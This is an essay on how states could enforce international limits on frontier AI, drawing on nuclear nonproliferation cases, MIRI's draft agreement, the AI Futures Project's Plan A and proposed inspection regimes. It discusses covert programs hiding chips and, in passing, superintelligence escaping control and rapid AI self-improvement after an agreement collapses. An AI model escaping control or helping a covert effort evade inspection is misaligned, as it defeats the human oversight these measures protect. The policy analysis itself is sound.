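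The point about imprecise limits is persuasive, but fortifying data centers would be weak evidence of hostility, as was Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the bombing. A government with harmless data centers would also fortify them once foreigners had sabotaged a few. A threat encourages openness only if states that respect the limits can trust their rivals to leave them alone. MAIM's proposed early warnings are small acts of sabotage, which would damage that trust before anyone had agreed on the limits.

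Abecassis would set the limits earlier, at chip manufacture or the concentration of chips in data centers, which outsiders can monitor more easily. States would then need fewer spies and have more time to respond. But such limits would forbid a lot of useful AI development years before it became dangerous.

### Nuclear programs that stopped without an attack

Several governments have abandoned nuclear weapons projects under pressure much milder than bombing. South Korea began a secret project in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops. It arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The United States threatened to hold up financing for South Korea's power reactors and to reconsider the alliance that protected it from North Korea. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976, although some weapons work continued quietly for several years. In 2004, it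 admitted that its scientists had extracted a tiny amount of plutonium in the early 1980s and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without telling inspectors.

Taiwan also depended on American protection. It promised in 1976 not to extract plutonium, but by the mid-1980s it was secretly building a new facility to do so. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, was passing information to the CIA, which brought him to the United States in January 1988. American officials then made Taiwan close its largest research reactor, and the weapons project ended.

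Libya had no such protector, but it wanted relief from sanctions. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, he agreed to give up his nuclear program. The invasion of Iraq may have frightened him, and in October the two governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The program was also going badly, and much of the equipment was still in crates. Foreign experts removed the most sensitive items within weeks, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004.

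Libya kept its agreement to give up its weapons programs, but in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons. A government that gave up a covert AI program would want protection against a similar overthrow, and sanctions relief provides little.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that people underestimate how well this kind of pressure works because of a selection effect. In the late 1970s, new American laws threatened to cut off aid to countries that traded in the most sensitive nuclear technology. Governments that depended on the United States then mostly did not start weapons projects. The governments that did start them were the least vulnerable to American pressure, so the sanctions that followed usually failed.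 South Korea and Taiwan had begun their projects before the threat was credible, which helps explain why pressure could still change their minds.

If Miller is right, governments should announce penalties for covert AI programs before anyone starts one, and those penalties would work best on countries that need foreign chips or protection. Neither the United States nor China depends on another country for protection. South Korea and Taiwan kept doing nuclear experiments after they first promised to stop, so even a dependent ally needs to be monitored for years after it agrees to stop.

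### Punishing or rewarding insiders

Chang's part in ending Taiwan's project suggests that enforcers could find covert AI programs with few resources by giving the programs' staff a reason to report them. Heavy penalties for forbidden research would discourage people from joining a covert program, but they would also discourage existing members from admitting their involvement. Enforcers could keep much of the deterrent and still learn about the program by promising immunity to whoever reports it first.

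Competition authorities use this approach against companies that secretly fix prices. In 1993, the US Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first company that confessed before an investigation started. Confessions rose from about one a year to about one a month.

Even a small change in willingness to talk could matter in a large program. If each of 500 employees has a 0.1% chance of coming forward each year, there is a 39% chance that at least one will. If each has a 1% chance, that rises to 99%. These figures assume that employees decide independently, which is optimistic because a government can choose loyal staff, watch them and threaten their families. The CIA got Chang's family out along with him. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, had no such help. Israeli agents kidnapped him in Rome, and he spent 18 years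 in prison.

Rewards would also attract false or exaggerated reports, which would be especially dangerous if enforcers responded by bombing a site rather than asking to inspect it.

### MIRI's draft agreement and the problem of cheating

An agreement can promise that declared projects will be safe from attack, which an attacker acting alone usually cannot. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and supervision, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025.

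The agreement would also ban research that makes AI more capable or efficient. The computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year, so without the ban, inspectors would have to look for clusters a third as large each year. Within a few years, they would be looking for ordinary consumer computers. MIRI regrets having to restrict research but thinks no halt could last otherwise.

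The draft treats action by one country as nearly useless. MIRI expects that if the United States alone stopped, a Chinese company would reach the present American frontier in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably get there within a couple of years.

Critics say governments would sign such an agreement and then cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it expanded its biological weapons program. A MIRI researcher answers that cheaters would need chips and new methods, and that inspectors would look for both. Auditors could work full time inside companies such as OpenAI, as government inspectors already do at American nuclear power stations. These companies would stop developing new models but keep selling products based on existing ones. The researcher also expects that leaders who believed superintelligence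 could kill everyone would spend billions on better inspection if the first inspections proved inadequate, and would tell any country that refused inspection that they were prepared to destroy its AI infrastructure.

The Soviet precedent is a weak objection to this agreement, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The agreement's reliance on shared fear is a bigger problem. A government that expected superintelligence to make it powerful, and did not expect to lose control of it, would have a motive to sign, let its rivals stop, and continue in secret.

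The threat of destruction could also push governments to hide their programs, as it did in Iraq. MIRI's version of the threat is better designed than a surprise attack, since a country can avoid destruction by admitting inspectors. But inspectors were visiting Osirak before Israel bombed it and were working in Iran when the strikes began in 2025. A government that knows this history may doubt that admitting inspectors would protect it.

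### Drug cartels and surplus chips

One reader of MIRI's defence asked how anyone could stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. Cartels are rich and hard to defeat, and they like unusual weapons. If frontier AI were outlawed, they might acquire chips that nobody could legally use and recruit researchers who had lost their jobs.

The MIRI researcher agreed that the problem was not trivial, but rejected the assumption about surplus chips. The draft lets owners keep using their chips to run today's models under supervision, so most chips would still have paying customers. Governments would crack down on smuggling to the cartels. Few people know how to build a frontier model, and the researcher expects most of them to refuse because of their beliefs, their colleagues and the law.

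Money would not be much of an obstacle to a big trafficking organisation. At the 2025 price, 10,000 H100s would cost a little over $300 million, not counting buildings and power. Engineers would be harder to get, since even well-funded governments have failed to build nuclear weapons for lack of people and good management. Enforcers could make recruitment harder by funding other work for these engineers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union and Japan helped fund civilian research by tens of thousands of former weapons scientists, partly so that they would not sell their skills abroad.

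### Outlawing chips or leaving them in use

Owners also have little reason to hide chips that they can declare and keep renting out, but an owner who expects to lose a chip might sell it to a smuggler. If outlawing chips raised the share that escaped a search to 5%, from the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.5%, the number hidden would rise from 300,000 to about a million.

A government could, however, expel the inspectors and use the legal chips for forbidden work. MIRI's draft agreement acknowledges that this could happen quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving other countries much longer to stop it. MIRI chose to keep the chips because people would lose useful AI services without them, and because an agreement to destroy them would be harder to negotiate.

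The United States and China each have far more legal chips than they could plausibly hide. A regime that leaves legal chips running therefore reduces the danger from covert programs but increases that from open defiance.

Governments could try to avoid both by buying the chips. At $31,000 each, the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would cost about $630 billion, which is less than the annual AI investment companies were approaching in 2026. Owners would probably want more, since they expect to profit from the chips, and a purchase would do nothing about governments that wanted them for military reasons.

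### Letting inspectors in without letting spies in

Bombing a site usually ends inspections there, as happened in Iran. Even in peacetime, governments find it hard to agree on how much access to give inspectors. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty signed later that year left underground tests legal.

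In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) expects AI inspections to cause a worse version of this dispute. To check a training run, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are doing. They could use this to work out how quickly the country could mobilise its compute and which sites do military work. The inspected government would restrict access to protect this information, which would make the other side less certain that it was complying. Politicians who disliked the agreement would then demand more intrusive inspections. Better analysis software would help inspectors catch cheating, but also extract secrets from the same records.

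Daley's partial remedy is to design checks that show whether a government is complying and reveal as little else as possible. The inspected government could confirm what information had left the site. He doesn't claim this would work against a determined state. He recommends that governments, companies and independent scientists begin testing such systems before treaty negotiations start.

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think governments could start instead with human inspectors. The United States and China would each send inspectors to work inside the other's frontier labs, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use. Most AI companies already log this material for their own purposes. Choussat and Khoja accept that the inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argue that a capable state can steal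 most of them anyway. If either country withdrew access, the other could fall back on export controls and cyberattacks.

The plan would probably catch a known lab doing forbidden work. It would do less to find an unknown lab, because it relies on manufacturers' sales records, satellite pictures and electricity use, which could miss a large number of chips if the owners tried to conceal them. The argument about secrets is stronger for companies than for armed forces. If a halt prevents companies from using new methods, they lose less by revealing the old ones, but a government still has military work to protect. It might move that work out of the inspected labs, and inspectors would then have to decide whether a nearby building they couldn't enter mattered.

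### A full halt or slow, supervised development

MIRI's proposal and the AI Futures Project's Plan A would have very different consequences for covert programs. MIRI wants frontier development to stop. Plan A would let licensed companies continue in monitored data centers, with the United States and China raising the permitted level of capability together. In the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

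Supporters of Plan A worry that after a full halt, a hidden program with even 100,000 chips might overtake everyone else. They don't have this worry while licensed projects are far ahead. A reply in *introduction for and reactions to plan a* estimates that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading labs had before the agreement. The table starts from that ratio and uses invented growth rates to show how long the program would take to catch up in effective compute.

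| Licensed projects | Covert program grows 50% a year | Covert program doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Stop immediately | 8 years | 5 years |
| Double every year for five years, then stop | 17 years | 10 years |
| Double every year indefinitely | Never | Never |

Supervised development doubles the time in each column, but the policy also affects which column applies. A halt that banned research would leave the covert program to find its own improvements, so it might grow at the slower rate and catch up in eight years. Under Plan A, companies would publish their methods, and the covert program could copy them. If that let it double every year, it would catch up in ten years, only two years later than under the halt.

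AI Futures Project's *Plan A* proposes improving licensed models mainly with more chips, on the grounds that better algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert programs and remain very uncertain.

Staying ahead is most useful if the main fear is that a covert program will let one country dominate the others. The licensed projects would have better AI for defence, and might use it to find the program. If the main fear is that any superintelligence would escape control, a hidden program becomes dangerous at the same level of capability whether or not someone else is ahead. MIRI has that fear about the licensed projects too, so from its point of view Plan A would reduce the danger from a hidden program by building something nearly as dangerous in public.

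A halt would also leave governments guessing how far a covert program could have got after ten or twenty years. One suggestion is for inspectors to run a small, closely supervised project with as many chips as they think a covert program might have, and see what it achieves. The MIRI researcher has mixed feelings about this. It resembles companies hiring hackers to test their security, but it could lead the inspectors to build what they were trying to prevent.

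### What happens if the agreement collapses

Plan A's reliance on chips creates a different danger, which Tom Davidson describes in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The world's compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and a hundredfold again by 2040, while the agreement held back the software needed to make the most of it. If the agreement then failed, AI systems could start improving one another with far more compute than they would have had if there had been no agreement.

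Davidson uses the group's estimate that ten times as much compute makes this process about five times as fast. On that estimate, a transition that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. The AI Futures Project's later post puts the speedup at six times, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8. Over that range, the transition in 2033 would take between six days and a month. Davidson also points out that companies would have published algorithms the agreement forbade them to use, and that a government that broke the agreement could adopt them all at once.

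Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. At the same yearly rate, the chance would be 73% over twenty years. Astral Codex Ten argues that the risk of collapse is a reason not to go too slowly, and cites the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A full halt that had to last for decades would face the same risk for longer, though fewer chips would be available when it ended if it had also stopped chip manufacture.

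Plan A would make each country's data centers easy for its rival to destroy. American data centers would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and the chips would stop working unless the other country kept sending them permission to run. Davidson doubts that a government would actually destroy or disable its rival's data centers. If the United States broke the agreement and China retaliated, both would lose nearly all their data centers, and by then the United States might already have copied its best models elsewhere, so China might prefer to keep its own compute and join the race.

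He leans towards stopping the growth of compute and letting software improve slowly. That would leave much less unused capacity to exploit after a collapse, and governments could still allow more chips later. But software improvements are the easiest thing for a covert program to copy. Governments might reduce this copying by favouring methods that work only on very large clusters or special chips, if researchers can find enough such methods.

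The choice depends partly on how likely each failure is. Governments that trust each other's inspectors but fear a hidden program have a stronger reason to let licensed projects use more chips. If they expect the agreement to break down within a few years, extra chips are harder to justify. Davidson notes that the speed of a collapse matters less to people who expect unrestricted development to end in disaster.

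### The American proposals of 2026

American proposals to pace or ban advanced AI differ in how they would affect developers' incentive to hide. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Choussat and Khoja report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. It favours agreement and inspection, and gives no developer a new reason to hide. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that evaluators work inside frontier labs and that the government have the power to block risky training. Under such supervision, companies that could keep selling products would have a strong reason to stay visible. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September,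 is closer to a full halt. Reason reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. If Congress passed it and other countries did not follow, developers could continue legally by moving abroad, so the first displacement might be open rather than covert.
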